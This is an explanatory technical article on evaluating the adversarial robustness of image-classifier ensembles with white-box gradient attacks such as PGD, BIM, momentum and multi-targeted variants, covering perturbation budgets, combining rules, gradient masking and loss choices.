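# White-box gradient attacks as a test of robustness for ensembles of image classifiers

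## What the test measures

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. The change is usually too faint for a person to notice. For example, a classifier that correctly labelled a photograph of a dog might label the altered version "cat". Ordinary neural networks have this weakness, and researchers have spent more than a decade trying to build classifiers without it. One approach is to train several classifiers and combine their outputs into one prediction. Researchers hope that a change that fools one member of this ensemble will not fool the others.

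Researchers test an ensemble by looking for a small change to each test image that makes the combined prediction wrong. They usually search with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in small steps along the gradient of a loss. They then report the robust accuracy, which is the share of images that the ensemble still classifies correctly. This share depends as much on how good the search was as on the ensemble itself.

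### The rules of the attack

The test limits how much the attacker can change an image, because otherwise the attacker could simply replace a dog with a cat. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard definition, under which x′ is an adversarial example for an image x with true label y if the distance between x and x′ is small and the classifier gives x′ a label other than y. Any wrong label counts unless the attack is targeted, meaning that it aims for a particular wrong class.

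Two measures of distance dominate. Write δ = x′ − x for the change, with one entry for each colour value of each pixel. Then

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, so an attacker can make a large change in a few places or a tiny one everywhere. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest distance the attacker may use.

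Papers state the budget ε on two scales. Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while most code rescales it to run from 0 to 1, so "8" in one paper and "0.031" in another are the same budget.

| ℓ∞ budget, 0 to 1 scale | Grey levels out of 255 |
|---|---|
| 0.0078 (2/255) | 2 |
| 0.01 | about 2.6 |
| 0.031 (8/255) | 8 |
| 0.1 | 25.5 |
| 0.3 | 76.5 |

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a solid grey square, so no classifier can beat guessing. How an ℓ2 budget converts to a change per value depends on how many values the image has. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values per image. Changing each value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74.

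In a white-box attack, the attacker may use the model's architecture, weights and gradients. Carlini and colleagues justify this level of access with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. They add that robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold.

With these pieces the target quantity has an exact definition. For a classifier F and N test images,

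$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\big[F(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big].$$

The bracket is 1 when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong. Because of the minimum, a single δ within the budget that causes a wrong label gives the image a score of zero. Some papers instead report the attack success rate, which usually counts only images that the classifier got right before the attack. Multiplying the accuracy on unaltered images by one minus that rate converts it to robust accuracy.

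### Three ways to combine members

Let the ensemble have M members. Member m gives class c a raw score, the logit $z_{m,c}(x)$, and a function called softmax turns its logits into probabilities $p_{m,c}(x)$ that add up to one. Three combining rules cover most of the literature:

$$\text{averaging probabilities:}\quad F(x)=\arg\max_c \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,c}(x)$$

$$\text{averaging logits:}\quad F(x)=\arg\max_c \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} z_{m,c}(x)$$

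$$\text{voting:}\quad F(x)=\arg\max_c \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_k z_{m,k}(x)=c\Big]$$

Summing instead of averaging doesn't change the label. The names of these rules can be misleading, though. Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*, write that their classifiers "vote", but their rule averages probabilities.

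The rules for combining members' outputs can disagree on the same image. Suppose an ensemble has three members and two classes, and the members' margins (the true class's logit minus the other's) are +2, +2 and −5. The average margin is −1/3, so averaging logits gives the wrong label, because one badly fooled member outweighs two correct ones. The corresponding probabilities for the true class are about 0.88, 0.88 and 0.01, which average 0.59, so averaging probabilities gives the right label, as does voting. If the two positive margins shrink to +0.5, the average probability drops to about 0.42 and only voting gives the right label.

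In *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) combined three CIFAR-10 classifiers, each produced by a different form of adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), and attacked the ensemble with perturbations of up to 8/255. When they summed the members' logits, robust accuracy was 51.9%. On the images this attack produced, two of the members alone were still right about 66% of the time, but the third was right only 48.8% of the time and so lowered the ensemble's accuracy. When the same members voted instead, the strongest attack tried left robust accuracy at 57.4%. Part of that gain may be illusory. A vote count has no gradient, so they had to attack the voting ensemble indirectly, and a weaker attack would also produce a higher number.

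### Why ensembles looked promising

Strauss and colleagues started from the observation that an attack that makes one network misclassify an image often fails on other networks trained for the same task. They trained ten CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. They then attacked with the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD that starts from the unaltered image, at ε = 0.02, or about 5 grey levels. Using one member's gradient, the attack cut the accuracy of a single classifier to 12% and that of the ensemble to 52%.

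*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (Adam and Speciel, 2020) explains geometrically why an ensemble might be hard to attack. Around each image, every member has a set of small changes that fool it, and the ensemble is hard to attack if these sets barely overlap. If each member is roughly linear near the image, a change lowers that member's confidence in the true class whenever it points against the member's gradient, as half of all directions do. If the members' gradients are also at right angles, as those of independently trained networks roughly are, only one direction in 2^M lowers the confidence of all M members at once. That is one in eight for three members and one in 1,024 for ten.

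Those odds overstate the ensemble's robustness, because a gradient attack does not pick its direction at random. Suppose the M gradients are at right angles and equally long. Moving against their sum lowers the confidence of every member. Each member's confidence falls 1/√M as fast, per unit of ℓ2 distance, as it would under an attack aimed at that member alone, so the attacker needs √M times the distance, or about 1.7 times for three members and 3.2 times for ten. Under these idealised assumptions, independent training increases the distance the attacker needs but does not remove the direction that weakens every member. Two members would lack such a direction only if their gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions.

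Adam and Speciel also count an attack as successful only if all members return the same wrong label. Robust accuracy is stricter on the defence because an attack succeeds whenever the combined label is wrong, even if some members are still right.

The early counter-evidence came from He, Wei and colleagues (2017), who tested in *Adversarial Example Defenses* whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They wrote a separate attack for each of three combinations, and each attack fooled the system on every image they tried.

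Only one of the three combinations was an ensemble of classifiers in the sense above. It had a generalist trained on all ten digits of MNIST, a set of handwritten numerals, plus up to twenty specialists trained on subsets of the digits. Its designers expected that no attacker could fool the generalist and all the relevant specialists together. He et al. added up the penalty terms of all these classifiers and minimised the sum along with the ℓ2 distance. The classifiers agreed on a wrong label for every resulting image, at an average distance of 2.50, 81.2% more than was needed to fool a single classifier. The other two combinations tried to detect altered images. One compared the classifier's outputs on the original image and on simplified copies of it. The other pooled three detectors on CIFAR-10 and raised the necessary distance from 0.11 to 0.18. Spread evenly over the image, 0.18 is less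 than one grey level per pixel value.

With an 81% increase, this ensemble would score visibly better than a single classifier at a budget between the two distances. He and colleagues refuted the stronger claim that combining weak components could produce a strong ensemble. Their detector experiment suggests that this fails because images made to fool one detector often fool another, as they did 96% of the time in one pairing.

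*ATHENA* (2020) proposed building members on differently transformed versions of the images, and argued that two or three transformations are too few but that many diverse ones can make up for each other's weaknesses. Having many members had not been enough to make the specialists robust, however. The longer version of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, from the same year, said that most other work on ensemble robustness "has not succeeded". Devvrit and colleagues got a more encouraging result, but their members were already robust on their own. The best of them scored 54.86% alone, and voting added two or three points.

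### Why the score is an upper bound

An attack that succeeds settles the matter for that image. Anyone can check that the altered image lies within the budget and that the label is wrong. An attack that fails proves nothing, since an adversarial example may exist that the search missed. Write δ_A for the change that some attack A returns. It is one candidate among all those in the minimum above, so

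$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[F(x_i+\delta_A)=y_i\big]\ \ge\ \mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon).$$

The left side is what a paper can measure. The right side is what its readers want to know.

For example, an ensemble might label 100 images correctly before any attack. A weak attack fools it on 40 of them, and the paper reports a robust accuracy of 60%. A stronger attack with the same budget fools it on 90, so its true robust accuracy on these images was never above 10%. If the weak attack fooled it on 4 of the 10 images that the stronger one missed, the upper bound drops to 6%.

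Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues explain how error under attack differs from ordinary test error in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). A test set gives an unbiased estimate of a classifier's usual error, and more images make the estimate more precise. The error an attack finds is biased because it always makes the classifier look more robust than it is, and a larger test set does not correct this. The bias can be very large. Their attacks lowered one ImageNet defence's accuracy from 75% to 0% at the same perturbation budget of 2/255, and a CIFAR-10 defence's from 75% to under 10% at 8/255. Adversarial training was the exception, and its accuracy of 47% hardly changed. These were single classifiers, but the robustness of ensembles has been overestimated too. Tramèr and colleagues lowered the scores of all thirteen published defences they examined,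 including several ensembles, and Yu, Gao and Xu found in *MORA* (2022) that leading attacks of the time substantially overestimated the robustness of ensemble defences.

Strauss and colleagues attacked their ensemble of ten classifiers with one member's gradient and then with the average of all ten gradients. The average uses more information about the ensemble, so it should have made the stronger attack. Yet the ensemble's accuracy was 68% under the averaged gradient and 52% under the single gradient, and they described the ensemble as more robust to the averaged gradient. Because both attacks had the same budget, the ensemble's accuracy under the worst attack within that budget could be no higher than 52%. The averaged-gradient attack gave a higher figure because it searched poorly for damaging inputs.

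The problem persists in recent work. *E-SMAD* (Naseem, Hu and colleagues, 2026) averages the logits of three members and tests the ensemble on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, with ten steps of size 0.01. BIM fooled it on 40.5% of the images and PGD on 88.7%, although the two attacks are nearly identical apart from PGD's random starting point. Given the ensemble's 91.8% accuracy on unaltered images, its robust accuracy is about 55% under BIM and about 10% under PGD. Comparisons between defences are also unreliable, because each attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the difference between two such bounds does not measure the difference in robustness. BIM fooled three older ensemble defences on every image, which puts the new one almost 60 points ahead, but under PGD the lead is 11 points.

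Only a proof can establish a lower bound on robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but note that proof methods mostly need networks designed for them and often certify much less robustness than the best unproved defences appear to have.

### A larger budget is a different question

An attack can fool more images if it searches better within the same budget ε, with more steps, more starting points or a better loss. This brings the measured figure down towards RA(ε), which doesn't change. Raising ε also lets an attack fool more images, but it changes RA(ε) itself. If the weak attack in the example fools 90 images after someone doubles ε, that result neither confirms nor refutes the 60% figure at the original budget.

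Carlini and colleagues also insist that an attack stay within the limits stated for the defence, including the choice of norm. If a defence is claimed to be robust up to an ℓ2 distance of 1.5, a failure under some ℓ∞ limit is worth knowing about but does not refute the claim. Naseem and colleagues also report that the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, fooled their ensemble on 100% of CIFAR-10 images. They state no cap on the distance for that attack, so the 100% cannot be treated as a tighter estimate of the same quantity as PGD's 88.7%.

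*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) treats robustness as a curve of robust accuracy against ε. The true curve cannot rise as ε grows, because every change allowed at a smaller ε is also allowed at a larger one. The curve measured with an attack lies on or above the true one. Two of the paper's terms can confuse readers used to work on defences. Its "ensembles" are sets of attacks, and its "query budget" is measured in passes through the model, so raising it improves the search without changing ε.

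## Running PGD against an ensemble

In PGD, an ensemble is a single function that maps pixel values to class scores. Each step takes more computation than it would with a single classifier, because the ensemble has several members. The attacker can also choose whether to attack the combined prediction or one member.

### The algorithm line by line

The attack takes an image x with true label y and an ensemble of M members. It has an ℓ∞ budget of ε and uses T steps of size α and up to R random starting points. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

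1. Classify x. If the combined label is already wrong, count the image as an error and go to the next one.
2. Pick a random start by adding to each pixel value its own random number between −ε and ε. Clip the result to the range 0 to 1.
3. Pass the current image through all M members, combine their outputs and compute a loss that rises as the prediction gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability.
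4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
5. Add α to each value whose gradient is positive and subtract α from each value whose gradient is negative.
6. Clip each value to within ε of the original, then to the range 0 to 1.
7. Classify the result with the ensemble's real combining rule. If the label is wrong, save the image and stop.
8. Otherwise go back to line 3 until T steps are done, then to line 2 for a new start. If all R runs fail, count the image as correct.

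Lines 3 to 6 amount to

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x^t} L(x^t,y))\big),\qquad \Pi(v)_i=\min\{\max\{v_i,\,x_i-\varepsilon,\,0\},\,x_i+\varepsilon,\,1\}.$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this the standard attack. The sign in line 5 discards the size of each gradient entry, which suits the ℓ∞ norm. If the loss were exactly linear near the image, the sign step would raise it by α times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and no other change of at most α per value could raise it more.

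The two clips in line 6 give the exact projection, the nearest allowed image, because each constraint limits each pixel value separately to an interval (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026, *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*). With an ℓ2 budget, the attacker instead divides the gradient by its length and shrinks any change longer than ε back to length ε. Clipping to the pixel range afterwards keeps the change within ε, since it only moves values back towards the original.

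Implementations differ most at line 7. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues check the label after every step, as above (*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, 2019). Dong, Liao and colleagues return the image from the last step, even if only an earlier image fooled the model (*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, 2017).

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues run 40 steps from each of three random starts on MNIST classifiers and keep the final image from the run that ended with the highest average loss across the models. This suits their goal of finding one image that fools many separate models, but on an ensemble it can discard a successful attack. Suppose an ensemble averages the logits of two members on a two-class problem. One run ends with member margins of −5 and +6, and another with −0.1 for both. The mean cross-entropy is about 2.5 for the first image and 0.74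 for the second, so the attack keeps the first. The ensemble classifies that image correctly because its average margin is +0.5, but it would have misclassified the discarded image, whose average margin is −0.1.

Stopping at the first success also saves a lot of computation on weak models. In tests on single classifiers of clothing photographs, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded the step at which each image first failed. Without adversarial training, the failures were concentrated immediately after the first of 20 steps. To measure how badly the ensemble fails as well, an evaluator can let the run finish and keep the image with the lowest combined margin.

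### FGSM, BIM and momentum

Several well-known attacks differ from PGD in only a line or two.

| Attack | Start | Steps | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (FGSM) | original image | one, of size ε | sign of the gradient |
| Basic iterative method (BIM) | original image | T, often of size ε/T | sign of the gradient |
| PGD | random point within the budget | T, of size α | sign of the gradient |
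| Momentum iterative method (MIM) | original image | T, often of size ε/T | sign of a running total of gradients |

Some papers call BIM "iterative FGSM" or simply PGD. The table follows *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which defines PGD as BIM with a random start. With a random start, the attack may have to travel farther to reach the edge of the budget. T steps of ε/T are just enough from the original image, but from a start near the opposite edge they get only about halfway across.

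Dong and colleagues introduced the momentum variant. At each step it updates a total

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\nabla_x L(x^t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\|_1}$$

and moves along the sign of g instead of the latest gradient. The constant μ sets how much of the past to keep, and μ = 0 gives back BIM. The idea is that accumulated gradients carry the image past small bumps in the loss where plain BIM would get stuck.

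Evaluations of ensembles often list results for several gradient attacks, but surviving each one may add little separate evidence of robustness, because there is reason to expect the results to agree. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of a few test images and found that the final images were far apart but had very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find images with much higher loss than PGD does.

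The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own adversarially trained networks. Two years later, Gowal and colleagues used much more computation and a different loss to lower the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 45.21% to 44.03%. But agreement between these attacks is little evidence about whether better ones exist. *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2021) reports results for PGD, BIM and MIM on 21 models, 18 of them ensembles of two or three members. The three results were within 0.8 points of each other on every model, so reporting all three adds little to reporting one.

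PGD alone can badly overestimate an ensemble's robustness. In one version of their ensemble, Bui and colleagues trained two members to be unsure about each other's adversarial examples. This version was meant for detecting altered images, and nobody claimed it was especially robust. At a budget of 8/255, PGD left its accuracy at 26.1%, BIM at 26.2% and MIM at 21.7%. SPSA, which estimates the slope of the loss by trying small changes instead of computing the gradient, left it at 5.3%. AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks, left it at 0.2%. When an attack that doesn't compute gradients does that much better than three that do, the most likely explanation is gradient masking, with PGD, BIM and MIM all failing because they follow the same misleading gradient.

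They usually share a loss as well. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that no single loss was reliable, and that switching losses partway through a run lowered robust accuracy by a little over one percentage point on average. Improving the steps while keeping the same loss may help about as little. In *RAID* (2025), a benchmark of detectors for AI-generated images, the attacker targeted several detectors jointly and then tested the resulting images on a detector left out of the attack. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, succeeded only 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points more often than plain PGD.

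FGSM adds the least to an evaluation that already includes PGD. He and colleagues warned that it can fail on images where iterative attacks succeed, so resisting it is little further evidence of robustness.

### One member or the whole ensemble

An attacker can run PGD on one member and hope that the result also fools the ensemble, or run it on the combined prediction. A small example shows how different these are. Let an "image" have just two pixel values, a and b, and let two linear members have the margins

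$$m_1=3a-b-0.8,\qquad m_2=-a+3b-0.8.$$

The ensemble averages its two members' margins, so its own margin is a + b − 0.8. At the original image, (a, b) = (0.5, 0.5), both members and the ensemble have a margin of 0.2. The perturbation budget is 0.12 in the ℓ∞ norm.

An attack on member 1 lowers a and raises b, while an attack on the average lowers both. The table shows an attack on member 1 that uses the whole budget, and an attack on the average with steps of 0.04 and no random start.

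| Attack | (a, b) | Member 1 | Member 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Member 1 only | (0.38, 0.62) | −0.28 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Average, one step | (0.46, 0.46) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Average, two steps | (0.42, 0.42) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Average, three steps | (0.38, 0.38) | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

The attack on member 1 thoroughly fools it but doesn't affect the ensemble, because member 2's margin rises by as much as member 1's falls. A larger budget wouldn't help, since the average margin stays at 0.2 along that direction. Averaging probabilities instead of margins gives nearly the same result, with the true class's probability falling from 0.550 to 0.547.

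The attack on the average succeeds at the third step. After two steps it has moved each value by only 0.08, and fooling this ensemble takes a move of more than 0.10. A researcher who stopped at two steps would wrongly score the image as robust at ε = 0.12. A single FGSM step of 0.12 would also have succeeded, but only because these members are linear.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree in real ensembles, whose members are less neatly opposed. Bui and colleagues tested a two-member CIFAR-10 ensemble that combined adversarial training with the diversity training of Pang and colleagues, which pushes members to disagree about the wrong classes. When PGD attacked one member directly, that member was right on 31.0% or 33.1% of images, depending on which member was attacked. The other member was right on about 62% of the same adversarial images, on average. When PGD attacked the combined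 prediction, the ensemble's accuracy fell to 42.9%.

The attack on the combined prediction made both members wrong on 49.5% of images. On another 7.6%, it fooled only one member, but that member's error was large enough to make the combined prediction wrong. A measure of transfer between members misses that 7.6%. *TRS* (2021), for instance, counts an untargeted adversarial example as transferring only if both models classify the original image correctly and the altered one incorrectly. An ensemble can therefore have low transfer between its members without being robust.

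An attack that is stronger against one member can be weaker against the others. Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and tested the resulting images on its successor, Inception v4. FGSM fooled v3 on 72.3% of images and v4 on 28.2%. Iterative FGSM fooled v3 every time but v4 on only 22.8%. Adding momentum to the iterative attack raised the v4 rate to 48.8% and still fooled v3 every time. So if a test attacks only one member, giving the attack more steps can make the ensemble look more robust.

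He et al. call an attacker "static" if the attacker doesn't know about the defence, and "adaptive" if the attacker knows about it and adjusts. They broke a specialist ensemble whose designers had tested it only against static attacks. Bui et al. apply these terms to ensembles according to whether the attacker knows how the ensemble combines its members. They use the adaptive attacker in their experiments, which is the right choice for a white-box test, but this only requires running a standard attack on the combined prediction. Elsewhere, an adaptive attack is one designed for the particular defence, which takes far more work. A paper on ensembles can therefore truthfully report an adaptive evaluation when the only attack used was plain PGD.

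Methods from the large literature on attacking several models at once may not suit an attack on the ensemble itself. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reviews attacks that average the models' probabilities, logits or losses to fool a different model. For that purpose, any average that transfers well will do. When the ensemble itself is the target, whether an attack succeeds depends on the ensemble's own combining rule.

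The main test should be the attack on the whole ensemble, but Strauss and colleagues found that it isn't always stronger in practice than an attack on a single member. It makes sense to run both attacks on each image and count the image as a failure if the ensemble's combined label is wrong for any of the resulting versions.

### Untargeted and multi-targeted runs

The attacks described so far are untargeted. A multi-targeted attack aims for each wrong class in turn and succeeds if any attempt produces a wrong label, so it measures the same robust accuracy as an untargeted attack. For an ensemble with combined class scores s_c and true class y, the attempt for target c maximises s_c − s_y.

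Gowal and colleagues use an example with one pixel value and three classes to show why a multi-targeted attack helps. Within the budget, the score for class 1 comes close to the score for the true class, 0, at the right-hand end but never exceeds it, while the score for class 2 exceeds it at the left-hand end. An untargeted attack on the margin moves towards whichever end increases the margin from its starting point. Half of all random starts lead to the right, where the attack gets stuck, so at least one of two starts succeeds 75% of the time. A multi-targeted attack uses one start for class 1 and the other for class 2, and always succeeds. In a harder version of the example, two untargeted starts succeed only 25% of the time.

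They also tested PGD on a million random linear classifiers. With three classes and two starts, untargeted PGD succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that had an adversarial example, and on 92.39% of those where only one wrong class could be reached. They prove that for any linear classifier with C classes and a convex set of allowed images, C − 1 targeted runs always find the best attack. The proof also holds for an ensemble of linear members that averages logits, because an average of linear functions is linear, but not for one that averages probabilities, because softmax is nonlinear.

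Neural networks aren't linear, so the practical gain from multi-targeted PGD varies. With equal computation, it lowered the accuracy of two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks about half a point further than well-tuned untargeted PGD did, to 44.05% rather than 44.51% for one and 53.07% rather than 53.70% for the other. On an MNIST network that is much less linear near its test images, untargeted PGD did slightly better, lowering accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for multi-targeted PGD. Random restarts were more useful there than extra targets.

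The gaps in Bui and colleagues' tests of ensembles are far larger. On CIFAR-10, 20-step multi-targeted PGD left robust accuracy 10 to 14 points lower than 100-step untargeted PGD. It also changed which methods looked worthwhile:

| Model, with adversarial training | Dataset | Untargeted PGD | Multi-targeted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members | CIFAR-10 | 39.7% | 27.7% |
| Two members plus diversity training | CIFAR-10 | 42.2% | 27.8% |
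| Single classifier | CIFAR-100 | 26.8% | 16.4% |
| Three members | CIFAR-100 | 32.8% | 16.6% |

Under untargeted PGD, diversity training seems to add 2.5 points on CIFAR-10, and combining three members 6 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Both gains nearly disappear under multi-targeted PGD. Bui and colleagues' method kept more of its advantage, with 31.9% accuracy for two members on CIFAR-10.

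The figures don't clearly support the explanation that targets help by making the attacker push all members towards the same wrong class, which diversity training is meant to prevent. The two-member ensemble with diversity training lost more accuracy than its plain counterpart, but with three members it lost less. Some of the gap between the targeted and untargeted results probably comes from a weak untargeted attack, as Gowal and colleagues tuned theirs for each network and found a much smaller gap. Even so, the untargeted accuracies in the table were clearly too high, and a reader who had only those would have overestimated the ensembles' robustness.

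### What a run costs

The natural unit of cost is one forward and backward pass through one member. For a single image, the most an attack can cost is

$$\text{members}\times\text{steps}\times\text{restarts}\times\text{targets},$$

where "restarts" includes the initial start and an untargeted run has one target. Take three members, 100 steps, five starts and the nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10. That comes to 13,500 passes per image, or 135 million for the full test set of 10,000 images. The untargeted version needs 15 million. Stopping at the first success can cut both figures sharply for a weak ensemble but saves little on a strong one, since the attack has to use up all its attempts on every image that survives. Attacking each member separately, with the same settings, costs about as much again as one attack on the whole ensemble.

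We can use the same count to check whether a comparison between attacks is fair. Bui and colleagues' multi-targeted runs on CIFAR-10 used 20 steps for each of ten labels, or 200 steps in total, while the untargeted run used 100. On CIFAR-100, the multi-targeted runs used 2,000 steps and the untargeted run used 100. With that many classes, targeting only the few wrong classes that score highest on the original image takes less computation. Gowal and colleagues found that targeting just the top two beat untargeted PGD that used the same amount of computation on three of the four CIFAR-10 networks they tried.

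## Getting a usable gradient from the combined prediction

On an ensemble, the gradient that PGD follows has to pass back through the rule that combines the members' predictions. Some rules shrink the gradient or reduce it to zero, which makes the measured robust accuracy too high. The attacker can use the gradient of a function other than the one that picks the label, as long as it leads to an image that the real ensemble misclassifies.

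### What each combining rule does to the gradient

Take two classes, and let member j have margin $m_j$. Its probability for the true class is $p_j=1/(1+e^{-m_j})$, the sigmoid of the margin. If the ensemble averages probabilities, the combined probability P of the true class has the gradient

$$\nabla_x P=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}p_j(1-p_j)\,\nabla_x m_j .$$

Each member therefore contributes in proportion to p(1 − p). That weight is about 0.235 for a margin of 0.5 and 0.0003 for a margin of 8, so a confident member adds almost nothing to the gradient. The problem is the ratio between the weights, which is about 700 here. If all the weights were similarly small, they would do no harm, because PGD's sign step ignores the overall size of the gradient.

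Suppose three members have margins of 0.5, 8 and 8. The sign step follows the first member's gradient at nearly every pixel. Fooling that member doesn't fool the ensemble, because the other two keep the average probability of the correct class above 0.66. The first member also continues to dominate the gradient after it is fooled. When its margin has fallen to −5, its weight is 0.0066, still 20 times that of each of the other two.

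Changing the loss applied to the averaged probabilities doesn't help in this example. With two classes, the cross-entropy is −log P and the margin loss (the other class's score minus the true class's) is 1 − 2P. Both rise as P falls, so both give the same sign step. The fix has to change how the members' outputs are combined. Dividing every member's logits by 4 before the softmax reduces the ratio of the weights from 700 to about 2.4, and averaging logits instead of probabilities makes all the weights equal.

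A vote has no useful gradient at all. A tiny change to the image almost never changes a member's label, so the count stays constant and its gradient is zero. Where a label does flip, the count jumps and has no gradient. The usual replacement is a softmax with a low temperature τ:

$$\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_k z_{m,k}=c\Big]\ \approx\ \frac{e^{z_{m,c}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z_{m,k}/\tau}} .$$

At τ = 1 the formula gives ordinary probabilities. As τ shrinks, the value for the member's top class approaches 1 and the values for the others approach 0. Yu and colleagues use τ = 0.1, which multiplies every logit by ten. The table shows a member's resulting weight in the gradient, leaving out the common factor 1/M.

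| Member's margin | Averaging logits | Averaging probabilities | Softened vote, τ = 0.1 | Real vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.235 | 0.066 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.105 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.0003 | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ | 0 |

The softened vote resembles the real vote more closely than averaged probabilities do, but its gradient is worse except for members that are already close to a mistake. If the attack makes no progress at a low temperature, raising the temperature makes sense.

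Yu and colleagues measured how much this matters by combining the same members in all three ways. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three members trained with DVERGE, a form of diversity training in which members learn from each other's adversarial examples. The attacks were PGD, with 100 steps and five restarts, and MORA, a stronger attack that they built for ensembles.

| Combining rule | DVERGE, ε = 0.01: PGD | MORA | With adversarial training, ε = 0.03: PGD | MORA |
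|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 44.5% | 25.3% | 44.9% | 42.7% |
| Averaging logits | 38.0% | 36.8% | 44.7% | 42.6% |
| Voting | 31.5% | 22.9% | 55.4% | 38.2% |

The ranking under PGD is wrong in both cases. Without adversarial training, averaging probabilities looks best but is actually more than 11 points worse than averaging logits. With adversarial training, voting looks 10 points better than the other rules but is actually 4 points worse. Devvrit and colleagues attacked their voting ensemble differently, so the results aren't directly comparable, but an error as large as PGD's 17 points on the voting ensemble here could easily account for the 5.5-point lead they found for voting.

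Averaging logits doesn't guarantee a good gradient. For an eight-member ensemble that averaged logits and whose training had pushed the members' gradients apart, accuracy was 53.7% under PGD but 30.7% under MORA.

### Cross-entropy, margin and difference of logits

Let $s_c$ be the ensemble's combined score for class c. This can be the average logit or the logarithm of the average probability, since a softmax turns those logarithms back into the same probabilities. Three losses are in common use:

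$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}=-s_y+\log\sum_c e^{s_c},\qquad L_{\mathrm{margin}}=\max_{c\ne y}s_c-s_y,\qquad L_{\mathrm{DLR}}=\frac{\max_{c\ne y}s_c-s_y}{s_{(1)}-s_{(3)}} .$$

Here $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The last loss is the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) from *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020).

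The gradient of the cross-entropy is $(p_y-1)\nabla s_y+\sum_{c\ne y}p_c\nabla s_c$. When the model is almost certain of the true class, every coefficient is close to zero and may be rounded to exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so a step that uses only the gradient's sign leaves the image unchanged. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 classifier with this problem. Its accuracy was 81.3% on unaltered images and 78.94% under PGD with cross-entropy at ε = 0.031. The attacked accuracy was the same with three step sizes, with and without momentum, and with APGD. Attacking with the margin loss instead lowered accuracy to about 40%. Dividing the logits by a constant also made the cross-entropy attack work much better, without changing any predicted label.

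Rescaling the logits isn't always enough. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a classifier whose largest logit was near 0 and the rest near −200. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered the classifier's accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. A loss written for its decision rule lowered accuracy to under 0.5%.

The margin loss is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong, and when it is applied to averaged logits, its gradient doesn't shrink as the ensemble's confidence grows. But it involves only one wrong class at a time, a weakness that multi-targeted runs address.

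Adding a constant to all the scores, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, does not change DLR. It needs at least three classes. Across 43 models, average accuracy under APGD was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with DLR. On individual models, the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better, so Croce and Hein consider DLR the more stable choice.

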